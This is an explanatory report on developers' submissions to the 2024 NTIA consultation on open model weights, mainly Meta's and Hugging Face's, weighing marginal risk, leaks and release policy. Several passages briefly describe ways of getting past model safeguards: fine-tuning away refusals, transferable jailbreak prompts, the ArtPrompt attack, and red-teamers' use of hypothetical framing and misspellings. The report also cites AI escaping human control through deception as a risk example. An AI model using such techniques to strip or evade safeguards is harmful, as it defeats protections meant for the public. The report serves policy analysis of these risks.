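# Developer submissions to the 2024 NTIA consultation on open model weights

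## What NTIA asked and why

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, opened a public consultation on open-weight AI models. Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine its output. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights, as Meta did with its Llama 2 language models. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and offer access only through a product or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. NTIA wanted to know whether the government should support open release, restrict it or leave it alone. Several hundred companies, trade associations, nonprofits and researchers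 responded, including most of the leading developers, and NTIA reported to the President in July 2024.

### What a copy of the weights allows

To train a model, a developer adjusts its weights on large amounts of data until the model behaves roughly as intended. NTIA (2024) explained when it announced the consultation that anyone who has the finished weights does not need to repeat that work. The saving can be large. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the Llama 2 family cost around $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips at a cloud price of $1.80 an hour.

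A customer of an API sends text to the developer and gets text back. The developer sees the request, can filter it, and can close the customer's account or retire the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machine, so a hospital or a bank can use it without passing confidential records to a third party. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data, can improve a model's Thai or its medical knowledge, but can also remove its refusals of dangerous requests. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Researchers can examine the model's internal computations. They can also rerun an old experiment on exactly the same model, which is hard with closed models because developers regularly retire them.

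Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer see what people do with the model or recall the copies. Two episodes had shown this before the NTIA consultation. When the British firm Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users soon got around its filter against sexual images, and pornographic offshoots spread, some depicting real people who had not consented. In early 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA models only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. Somebody leaked the weights almost at once, and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain.

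The line between open and closed models is less sharp than it appears from these cases. By January 2024, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its service, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can undermine a closed model's safeguards too. Open weights are also of little use to someone without the skill or computing power to run them.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden ordered the consultation in an executive order on AI that he signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 of the order, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), says that widely available model weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, had 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and send the President a report with recommendations. The consultation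 had to cover the risks of people fine-tuning such models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for research, including AI safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage these risks and benefits.

Section 4.6 concerns a legal category called dual-use foundation models. These models are trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from the rest), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and work across a wide range of contexts. They must also perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and escaping human control through deception.

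Technical safeguards do not take a model out of the category. This matters for open weights because a person who can fine-tune a model can often remove its safeguards, so the relevant measure is what the model could do without them. The order sets no test score at which a model qualifies, so developers could argue over whether any model then on the market did.

The computing threshold of 10^26 operations is in section 4.2 and is not part of the definition. Until the Secretary of Commerce set new technical conditions, any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the weights and how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The reporting duty depended on the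 amount of computing used in training, whether or not the developer then published the weights. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, about six months after NTIA had reported.

### The request for comment

NTIA published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024 and accepted answers until 27 March. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, joined other associations in asking for more time, though it dated its own comments 27 March.

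In its introduction, NTIA gave arguments on both sides. Open weights might help small firms and universities, let outside experts scrutinise models, strengthen competition in the markets that build on AI, and give people tools to resist authoritarian governments. But the lack of monitoring could make it easier to produce non-consensual intimate images and mass disinformation. NTIA also cited a less familiar worry, that open models help people attack closed ones. Zou and colleagues had found in 2023 that prompts that made open models produce objectionable content also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

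The questions themselves, more than 50 by the count in Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a summary of the Kapoor paper for general readers, fell into nine groups:

1. how to define "open" and "widely available";
2. how the risks of public weights compare with those of non-public weights;
3. what benefits public weights have over fully closed models;
4. whether releasing other components changes the risks or benefits;
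5. safety and other technical issues, including tests and safeguards;
6. legal and business effects, such as licences and competition;
7. voluntary, domestic and international ways to govern open models;
8. how to make decisions that survive changes in the technology;
9. anything else NTIA should consider.

The first group of questions had practical consequences for developers, since any future rule would apply only to weights that met the definition. NTIA asked whether weights become "widely available" once a certain number of entities hold them, and suggested 10,000 or 1 million as possible cut-offs. It also asked how long open models take to match the performance of closed ones. A longer lag would give officials more time to act after a dangerous capability appeared in closed models and before anyone could download a model that had it.

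In group 2, NTIA asked commenters to compare the security risks of open weights with those of closed models and of other software and information resources. Group 5, the most technical, asked which evaluations can show, before release, what risks or benefits publication would bring. It also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already out, at what cost, and how reliably. A day after the request appeared, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that a developer can stop further downloads, with the help of the sites that distribute the model, but cannot revoke the copies people already have.

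Group 7 dealt most directly with policy. NTIA asked what part the US government should play in setting risk metrics and standards, and in "supporting or restricting" the availability of weights. It named Hugging Face and GitHub, which both later filed answers, and asked whether hosting services like these should carry models that fail certain safety standards, and who should write those standards. It also mentioned "responsible capability scaling policies" and "preparedness frameworks" as possible aids to release decisions. These phrases are close to the names Anthropic and OpenAI had given their internal rules. In group 8, NTIA returned to the 10^26 threshold and asked whether computing power would remain a useful measure of risk in the long term, particularly for open weights.

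Commenters did not have to answer every question. NTIA asked them to leave out confidential information because it would generally post submissions unchanged. A company relying on unpublished test results therefore had to disclose them to its rivals or argue without them.

NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments on 5 April. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a digest by the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open-source software, gives the number as 362. Neither organisation explains the difference. Comments posted after NTIA's count could account for it, but that is a guess.

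Submissions to the docket were advisory. NTIA had not proposed a rule, and section 4.6 did not oblige it to adopt what commenters wanted. NTIA's report to the President was also advisory. NTIA could recommend that the government monitor or restrict open weights, but section 4.6 gave it no power to do either. The binding duties on companies were the reporting requirements in section 4.2, which rested on the Defense Production Act.

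### Marginal risk

The Kapoor paper, published on 27 February, supplied much of the vocabulary for group 2. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led it, with 23 co-authors. These included employees of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, all of which later filed submissions. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was an author. The paper states that its views are the authors' own and not necessarily their employers', but it came largely from people who work with open models.

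Marginal risk here means the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open weights create beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. Stanford HAI gives biological weapons as an example. In October 2023, researchers at MIT reported that open language models could help a malicious user find information about making pandemic pathogens, and concluded that policymakers should prevent the spread of weights. They had not checked how much of this information a person could find online anyway. The think tank RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither study found that participants with a language model were significantly better at finding the information than participants with only the internet. This weakens the MIT argument considerably. The two studies are weaker evidence about open weights as such, because they compared language models with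 the web, and their results apply to the models of that time.

To make such comparisons systematic, Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling, the method by which computer security specialists work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people behind it and the resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
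3. Establish what defences exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They worked through the steps for automated vulnerability detection, the use of a model to find exploitable flaws in software. Attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they already have an advantage because they need only one flaw while defenders must close them all. They also have free tools, such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unexpected input to make it fail. Defenders run the same tools first, layer their protections and pay outsiders who report bugs. On the fourth step, the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. It was also unclear whether a closed model would have stopped them, since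 a request to find bugs looks the same from an attacker and a defender. When the authors gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, both spotted the flaw. Defenders could add language models to their own tools, and they have better access to the systems under attack. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders keep better access to the best tools and use them. The conclusion also depends on a more fragile assumption, that better models do not shift the balance dramatically towards attackers.

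The same six steps gave the opposite result for sexual images of real people. Older tools such as Photoshop could produce these images, but open image models can be tuned to a specific person, and some run on an ordinary phone or laptop. Users of open models can also easily bypass restrictions that a closed developer can enforce. People had already been harmed. The paper concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that there was no easy defence.

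They then graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: spear phishing (scam emails tailored to the recipient), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Only the study of child sexual abuse material, by Thiel and colleagues, covered every step. On the central step, evidence of marginal risk, the studies of voice cloning and intimate imagery had only part of what was needed, and the other four, including the MIT study, had nothing. The authors added that an incomplete study need not be wrong, but it cannot show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

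According to the Open Source Initiative, researchers from Stanford and Princeton urged the government to base policy on marginal risk, as did the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the paper's project page, and NTIA adopted the concept in its July report.

The framework cannot determine whether a model should be released. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no way to weigh risks against benefits or to count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. The result also depends on the baseline. A model may add little to what earlier open models can do, but a lot to what the internet offered before any of them existed. The paper leans towards openness on the burden of proof, because Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to impose heavy compliance costs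 on open developers only with sufficient justification. Someone more worried about the next generation of models could use the same thin evidence to argue for tests before release, because nobody can take the weights back afterwards.

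## Meta: open release makes models safer and keeps America ahead

Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 language models eight months before NTIA's deadline, so a rule against open release would have affected it directly. In a 48-page submission, Meta argued that open release generally makes models safer and that restricting it would give other countries the lead in AI. It defended the safety claim mostly by reasoning, with a few examples. It supported the claim about American leadership with forecasts and two precedents, US controls on encryption and US rules on dealing with the Chinese firm Huawei.

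### What Meta meant by open

Meta asked NTIA not to strive for a strict definition of openness. Openness is a spectrum, because a developer can publish some components of a foundation model, such as its weights, training data, code or documentation, and withhold the rest. With Llama 2, Meta published the weights, a research paper and a model card (a short document on a model's abilities, limits and test results). It withheld the training data, partly because the data might expose personal information. Anyone who wanted the weights had to accept a licence and a policy that forbids uses such as unlawful discrimination in jobs, credit or housing and planning activities that could kill or injure people.

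Meta called this "open source". In software, the term normally means that anyone may use a program for any purpose, so a licence that forbids some uses would not qualify. Meta acknowledged that the meaning was less clear for AI. The idea of a spectrum of openness also supported Meta's argument, because if the right degree of openness depends on the model, the developer seems best placed to choose it. Meta wanted developers to keep making that choice separately for each component.

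Meta suggested that NTIA call weights "widely available" only when a frontier model gets an open release. It pointed NTIA to the *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, published in October 2023. The guidance sorts models by capability, from specialised ones with a narrow purpose up to "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models, and releases by access: open, restricted to an API or hosted service, closed development, or research only. Its recommended precautions depend on both. Meta's capability test is more sensible than the user counts NTIA had floated, since a weak model does little harm however many people have it. Meta did not say whether Llama 2 would meet the test.

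Meta had helped write the guidance, and Joelle Pineau, its vice president for AI research, was vice-chair of the Partnership's board. But the guidance was stricter than Meta's description of it. The 2023 version advised developers of frontier models to start with staged and restricted access, and to consider open release only once they were confident in their handling of the risks. Meta mentioned only "additional recommendations" on how to conduct an open release safely.

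### Phishing and marginal risk

Meta applied Kapoor and colleagues' idea of marginal risk to phishing. It noted that criminals sent scam emails long before language models existed. Meta added that an email does damage only when the recipient acts on it, so the best defences, such as multifactor authentication, work no matter who or what wrote it. Language models can also help detect phishing. Meta concluded that restricting access to them would achieve little.

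Meta's point about defences is sound, and Kapoor and colleagues had found no evidence of marginal risk in the phishing study they graded. But the recipient's role does not mean that models leave the risk unchanged. If one criminal can write a thousand personalised messages in an afternoon, more people will receive a convincing one, and Meta acknowledged that models could produce sophisticated phishing emails at scale. It needed figures on how much cheaper or more persuasive models make the emails. Instead it cited a study by Fredrik Heiding, Bruce Schneier and others for its result on detection, although the study also looked at how well models write phishing emails.

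Phishing was also a convenient example for Meta, which cited the paper by Kapoor and colleagues twice but did not discuss the paper's opposite finding on fake sexual images.

### Outside scrutiny

Meta's main safety claim was that outsiders who can examine a model find its faults faster than the developer's own staff would. Its best example is BlenderBot 2, an earlier chatbot. Researchers found ways to trick it into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to these tricks. Meta also counted "dozens" of improvements, feature requests and bug reports from developers who used Llama 2, but did not say how many concerned safety. Researchers at the University of Maryland used OPT, a language model Meta released in 2022, in their work on watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in generated text so that software can recognise it.

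These cases show that open weights help research, but they are weaker evidence that open models are safer than closed ones. The BlenderBot fix went into the next model but did not change existing copies of the old one. Meta also cited ArtPrompt, an attack that disguises forbidden words as pictures made of keyboard characters. The researchers had tested it on closed models as well as on Llama 2, which shows that outsiders can find at least some faults through an API.

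Meta then compared models with ordinary software, crediting the open-source community with finding and fixing the security flaws Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. But two of these flaws went unreported for years even though anyone could inspect the code. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014, and Shellshock was in the open-source program Bash for about 25 years. Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in commercial processors.

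Open models also differ from OpenSSL in how developers can fix flaws. OpenSSL's maintainers could publish a corrected version for administrators to install, but Meta admitted that the developer of an open model cannot issue patches this way. Correcting the weights may require new training, and a user who benefits from the flaw can keep the old copy.

### Whether closed weights stay closed

Meta argued that closed models are not necessarily safer, because their weights may become public and similar open models will exist anyway. It said closed weights can leak through poor security, a dishonest employee, or model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by querying it.

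This is right as a warning to closed developers, but it does not show that the two kinds of release are equally risky, because a closed model may never leak. Suppose a closed model has a one in ten chance of leaking within a year. Nine times out of ten, the people who would misuse the weights do not have them that year, whereas open release gives them the weights on the first day. A thief may also keep the weights private, as a foreign intelligence service probably would. Delay also gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses that a new model would help attackers exploit.

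Meta's evidence for leaks was weak. It cited the US Justice Department's arrest of a former Google engineer in March 2024, but that case concerned trade secrets about Google's AI computing systems, not a model's weights. The best-known public leak of weights involved Meta's own first LLaMA models. The submission leaves out that leak and presents the models' initial release to researchers as an example of careful, step-by-step publication. Meta also promised to treat the weights of its unreleased frontier models as core intellectual property and to limit access to staff who needed them, which makes sense only if secrecy gives some protection.

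Meta argued more convincingly that if a closed model is stolen, only its developer knows enough to limit the damage, because nobody outside the company has studied it. This is a real drawback of secrecy, although a developer can reduce it by giving outside testers access without publishing the weights.

Meta cited the work of Zou and colleagues, which NTIA had cited as a concern about open models, to show that the safeguards on APIs also fail. Both uses are fair. Meta's evidence supports its claim that closed models are not inherently safer, but not the stronger claim it went on to make within three pages, that open models are in general "a safer option".

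### Whether open models were catching up

Meta's argument about leaks depended on its forecast that equally capable open models would exist anyway. Meta wrote that the performance of open and closed models was converging and that there was no evidence to the contrary. Its example was that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But GPT-3 dates from 2020 and Llama 2 from July 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2 and a year before Meta made its claim. The comparison shows that an open model had overtaken a three-year-old closed one, which could happen whether the gap was shrinking, stable or growing. To show convergence, Meta would have had to measure the gap on at least two dates. Meta cited a blog post that, judging by its title, also compared Llama 2 with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, but it reported only the comparison with GPT-3.

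NTIA asked how long open models take to match closed ones. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate because there were too many variables. It then listed variables such as whether a customer gets Llama 2 from Meta or through a cloud service, how complex the application is, and how experienced the customer's engineers are. These determine how quickly a business can put a model to use, which NTIA had not asked about.

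Meta gave better evidence in a footnote, where it cited the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The institute claimed that its own open model, Falcon 180B, was among the three best language models in the world, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-Large. But in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2024) argued that growing costs and secrecy could lengthen the lag. Meta gave some support to this view, citing an estimate that training a new large language model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years and adding that publishing such a model might not make business sense.

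Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was franker in a letter of July 2024, four months after the deadline. He wrote that Llama 2 had only been comparable to an older generation of models, but that Llama 3 was competitive with the best. Meta would have had a stronger case for convergence in July than in March.

### Red-teaming and safety tools

Meta says more than 350 people, including employees, contractors and outside vendors, red-teamed Llama 2. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. The testers tried to get the model to help with crimes such as human trafficking and to produce sexual content, unqualified medical advice and private information. They used hypothetical questions, misspellings and long conversations to get past the model's refusals. Meta also tested whether Llama 2 could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber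 weapons.

The figure of 350 measures testing effort, but the submission does not state how often the testers succeeded, what the weapons tests found, or which findings would have stopped the release. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests also have limited value when its weights are open, because users can train the refusals away.

In 2023 Meta also entered Llama 2 in a public test at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. By Meta's count, more than 2,500 people took part. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI submitted models too, so the event showed that many outsiders can test a model without having its weights.

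CyberSecEval and Llama Guard are more substantial evidence. Meta published both as part of Purple Llama, its collection of safety tools. CyberSecEval is a benchmark for cybersecurity risks, which Meta used to check its programming model Code Llama-Instruct before release. Llama Guard is a separate model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. Other developers can use these tools and check how they work, which they cannot do with a company's private tests. But Llama Guard protects people only if whoever runs the model installs it, so it can make a hospital's chatbot safer without preventing fraudsters from misusing the same model.

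Meta wanted red-teaming to remain optional for some models, partly because of its cost. It cited a range of $10,000 to $85,000 from a guide to penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into an organisation's computer systems. Even if testing a language model costs several times as much, that is little compared with the millions Llama 2 cost to train.

### Growth and government use

Meta cited two economic forecasts, but both cover AI as a whole and are weak evidence for open weights in particular. In October 2023, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast for US growth to 2% in 2027 and 2.3% by 2034 because of AI. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion to the world economy.

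The examples from the federal government have a similar weakness. Meta listed six agencies under a heading about the importance of open foundation models, but only NASA's example was such a model. NASA developed it with IBM to analyse satellite images, and users can adapt it to map floods and wildfires. The National Institutes of Health had published a dataset of 32,000 CT images, and the Defense Department's Project Maven used TensorFlow, a software framework from Google. For the Agriculture Department, the Census Bureau and the General Services Administration, Meta described uses of AI without showing that the models were open. Meta also said that agencies and contractors were already using Llama 2 or proposing to, and cited a newspaper article on the Department of Homeland Security.

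Meta offered better evidence of private demand. More than 800 applicants sought grants from Meta to use Llama 2 for social purposes. The Dana-Farber Cancer Institute planned to use it to match cancer patients with clinical trials, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center planned to use it to answer questions about medical images in several languages. These applications describe plans rather than results. Meta also mentioned Meditron, a medical model that hospitals can run on their own machines, which gives them privacy that closed services cannot easily match.

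### Encryption and Huawei

Meta called American restrictions on open models the most severe risk in the debate. It argued that other countries would continue to publish models, developers around the world would build on those, and the United States would lose business and influence over AI rules. The models that replaced American ones might come from authoritarian governments and be censored. Meta cited two precedents for this argument.

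The first is encryption. Meta said that the US government once restricted the export of certain encryption in early web browsers and later abandoned many of the limits. Meta cited no source, but the history largely supports its account. In the 1990s, American companies could generally export browsers only with weak encryption keys, and the government relaxed the rules substantially in 2000. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still force some connections to use the weak keys.

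The precedent only partly fits AI. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a capable model can also help its user attack others. The controls failed partly because programmers outside the United States could already obtain strong encryption. An American restriction on open models would fail for the same reason only if foreign developers published models of similar strength, so the argument again depends on convergence. Meta also claimed that the US government had historically regarded some software as protected speech under the First Amendment. In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, private plaintiffs made that argument, and the government fought them in court.

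Meta's other precedent concerns technical standards for 5G mobile networks. After the Commerce Department put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, American companies were unsure what they could discuss in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back. Meta cites a law firm's summary, which supports its claim that the rules discouraged American participation. Meta also said the rules had "facilitated market dominance by Huawei", but Huawei was already the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment before the blacklist. The department solved the participation problem in 2020 by clarifying the rules with an exception for standards work. Since Huawei stayed on the list, the episode supports having clear rules more than having none.

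Meta relied on foreign developers' own claims as evidence of competition from abroad. Baidu said that its Ernie 4.0 was more capable than GPT-4, and Alibaba said that Qwen-VL-Max beat GPT-4's image-reading version on some benchmarks. Ernie 4.0 was a closed model, so it showed that China could compete in AI but not that China would fill a gap in open models.

Meta also expected American open models to spread American values, because developers abroad would build on models free of censorship. Open weights limit this effect, since a government could fine-tune Llama 2 into a censored chatbot. The licence permits fine-tuning, and Meta acknowledged that users could remove the model's guardrails.

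### What Meta conceded

NTIA asked whether anyone could regain control of published weights. Meta answered that it knew of no technical method that determined and well-resourced actors could not overcome. It said it therefore focused on assessing and reducing risks before release.

Meta had also decided against openly releasing some models. It published a demonstration and a research paper for Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds, but gave the model only to a small group of researchers because people could use it to imitate someone's voice. It also did not publish a model that reconstructs images from brain activity, and gave no separate reason. Meta thought it might be right to let researchers study some highly advanced or novel models before any wider release.

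Meta argued that whether publication makes a model safer depends on the model, and that the developer should make that judgment. It had withheld Audiobox for safety reasons. Meta also acknowledged that a company running an API can check outputs and vet users, and that state and criminal groups would probably use open models, though it thought they would use closed ones as well.

### What Meta asked for

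The first of Meta's eight recommendations was that the government minimise restrictions on open models. In most of the others, Meta asked the government to take on work. It wanted more money and faster progress for the US AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing advanced AI within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It also wanted agreements between the institute and its foreign counterparts, federal legislation built on common standards, and protection for American companies against foreign demands to hand over their models.

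Meta wanted NIST to standardise threat models and evaluations for the industry, covering harms from fraud and child sexual exploitation to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It argued that the government should not require particular tests until experts agreed on good ones, because a mandatory benchmark could be unreliable or soon out of date. This was a reasonable worry in March 2024, when NIST's work under the executive order had only begun. But developers could keep publishing weights while the standards were being developed. Meanwhile, Meta relied on its own assessments, and its submission did not name a test result that would make it withhold a language model.

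Meta also rejected computing power as a long-term measure of risk, arguing that computing costs were falling and that a small model with good fine-tuning could be as dangerous as a larger one. Both points count against making the executive order's threshold permanent. Meta went too far when it wrote that computing power does not correlate with dangerous ability. It cited scaling laws as support, but these are observed patterns in which models improve with more computing power, data and parameters, so they give reason to expect at least a rough correlation.

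Meta suggested that websites hosting models could tell users whether a model had met accepted benchmarks. It also said government agencies should face stricter rules when they use AI in decisions about benefits or policing, whether or not the model is open. In general, Meta wanted the law to address how people use models, not the technology itself.

### What Meta released afterwards

In July 2024, Zuckerberg committed to open release more firmly than the submission had. His letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, accompanied Llama 3.1, an open-weight family whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. He argued that open models should be safer because more people can examine them, and that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them. He added that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them was not its business.

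Meta's next generation of models, Llama 4, fell short of expectations in April 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta AI*, and the company responded by investing billions in computing and staff. In July 2025, Zuckerberg published a memo on "personal superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that serves individual users. He still wanted to share its benefits widely, but wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark when it introduced the model in April 2026.

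Meta returned to open models in August 2026 with the smaller Muse Glimmer. With the release, Zuckerberg called for lower US barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, 2026), and Meta promised more such releases. Zuckerberg also published a manifesto in favour of openness (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). Three weeks later, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

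Meta kept its most advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed in October. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons for generally keeping the most advanced models closed. The security concerns might include chemical and biological misuse. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that, according to the model card, without safeguards Meta could not rule out that the model reached its high-risk threshold for such misuse. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. A company can maintain these protections on its own servers but cannot enforce them on a downloaded copy. The decision to release the weights therefore matters a great deal for a model like Muse Wonder, although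 Meta argued in 2024 that the focus should not be on whether a developer releases them.

Three days after launching Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's internal safety framework. The model card included detailed results, but Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights. The release came six months after the first, closed Muse Spark, which made it close to the staged release that the Partnership on AI had recommended.

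Muse Spark Open's terms are more restrictive than the word "open" suggests. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model through an API. The Chinese developer DeepSeek sets no such limit. Financial Express also treated DeepSeek's models as the standard for open AI, while Meta claimed a record only among American models. In 2024, Meta had warned that a legal restriction would leave a vacuum for other countries to fill. Chinese developers have since become strong rivals in open models, even though American companies could still publish their weights. Companies can leave the same vacuum by choosing to keep their best models closed.

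Meta also now sells access to its models. Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that openness cost the company little because it did not do so. Its latest model, Muse Ember, came out on 9 November 2026 at $0.10 per million input tokens, the small units of text by which developers bill customers. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that customers can get it through Meta's own API, Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud, and mentions no downloadable weights.

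## Hugging Face: openness as a matter of degree, seen from the main hosting site

Unlike Meta, which answered NTIA as a company that gave away its own models, Hugging Face mostly distributes models made by others. Based in the United States and France, it runs the Hub, a website where developers upload model weights, datasets and demonstration programs for others to download. It also writes free software for running models and publishes some models of its own, such as its SmolLM family of small language models. By the company's count, the Hub had more than 1.5 million public models in March 2025.

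NTIA had a practical reason to ask about hosting services, since a host can still stop new downloads after a model's release. In a 20-page submission with 156 footnotes, Hugging Face wanted NTIA to look beyond weights when defining openness and to aim policy at particular uses of AI. It did not say explicitly whether a host should refuse a model that fails a safety standard.

### Degrees of openness

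Hugging Face treated "open" and "widely available" as separate questions. It recommended judging a model's openness by considering at least the datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. Researchers who have the weights avoid the cost of training, but the weights do not show what data the developer used or why. Researchers studying the source of a model's biases will often learn more from the dataset.

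Hugging Face considered who has access to a model more important to its availability than how many people do. An API can give millions of people use of a model that no independent researcher can inspect. The company suggested gating, where an organisation, ideally an independent one, approves applicants for specific research projects. This is good advice about who should get access, but NTIA also needed to know when so many people hold a model's weights that nobody can contain them, and breadth of access does not answer that question.

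Behind this answer lay earlier work by Irene Solaiman, who led Hugging Face's policy team and had been first author of OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged AI systems by six levels of access:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected outputs | Google's Imagen |
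| Gradual or staged | More access over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's website or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

The further down the table a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can audit it and the less control the developer has over misuse. Solaiman did not think full openness was always best, but she also warned that closed development concentrates power in a few rich companies.

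Hugging Face did not reproduce this scale for NTIA and cited the paper only in a footnote on safeguards. The scale would have been hard to turn into a rule because a model released in stages moves between levels, as GPT-2 did before becoming fully downloadable. The steps are also unequal for NTIA's purposes, because a developer can withdraw every kind of access except to weights already downloaded.

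### Whether open models follow closed ones

NTIA asked for evidence that weights like those of closed models would become widely available. Hugging Face first pointed to staged releases, naming GPT-2, LLaMA and Stable Diffusion. Only GPT-2 fits that description well. According to Solaiman, OpenAI released it in four sizes, from smallest to largest, over nine months in 2019 while studying its effects with outside partners.

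Stability AI also planned to release Stable Diffusion in steps, offering it on a hosted service before publishing the weights. But the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened, whereas Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or even years. LLaMA became public only through a leak. Weeks earlier, Solaiman had warned that gating is unreliable for downloadable models because researchers can pass files to one another. The two cases show how easily weights leak once a developer shares them, but they provide little evidence about a model like GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI never gave to the public.

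Hugging Face then made a broader claim: "All recent prominent closed models have been followed by an open comparable alternative." Its example was GPT-3, which it said OpenAI had offered through an API in 2021, followed in 2022 by BLOOM and Meta's OPT. The API actually dates to June 2020, according to Solaiman's own reference list, so the gap was about two years, not one. Hugging Face may have been thinking of November 2021, when OpenAI dropped the waiting list.

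"All" was also too strong. No open-weight model had yet clearly matched GPT-4, and Meta did not claim to have caught up with the best models until July 2024, some 16 months after GPT-4 appeared. Hugging Face's expectation therefore held up better than its statement of fact. A safer claim would have been that open models had followed closed ones one or two years later. NTIA had asked for an estimate of this delay, but the company said only that timelines vary and that responsible open projects will take longer because they deal with legal and ethical problems before release.

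The submission also cited a report that Databricks, a data and AI company, had trained a competitive language model for $10 million. Hugging Face concluded that cost was unlikely to keep the best models in the hands of their current developers. Meta, by contrast, had cited a forecast of more than $1 billion for a new model. Both could be right, since matching last year's model can cost far less than building next year's.

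### When open weights add risk

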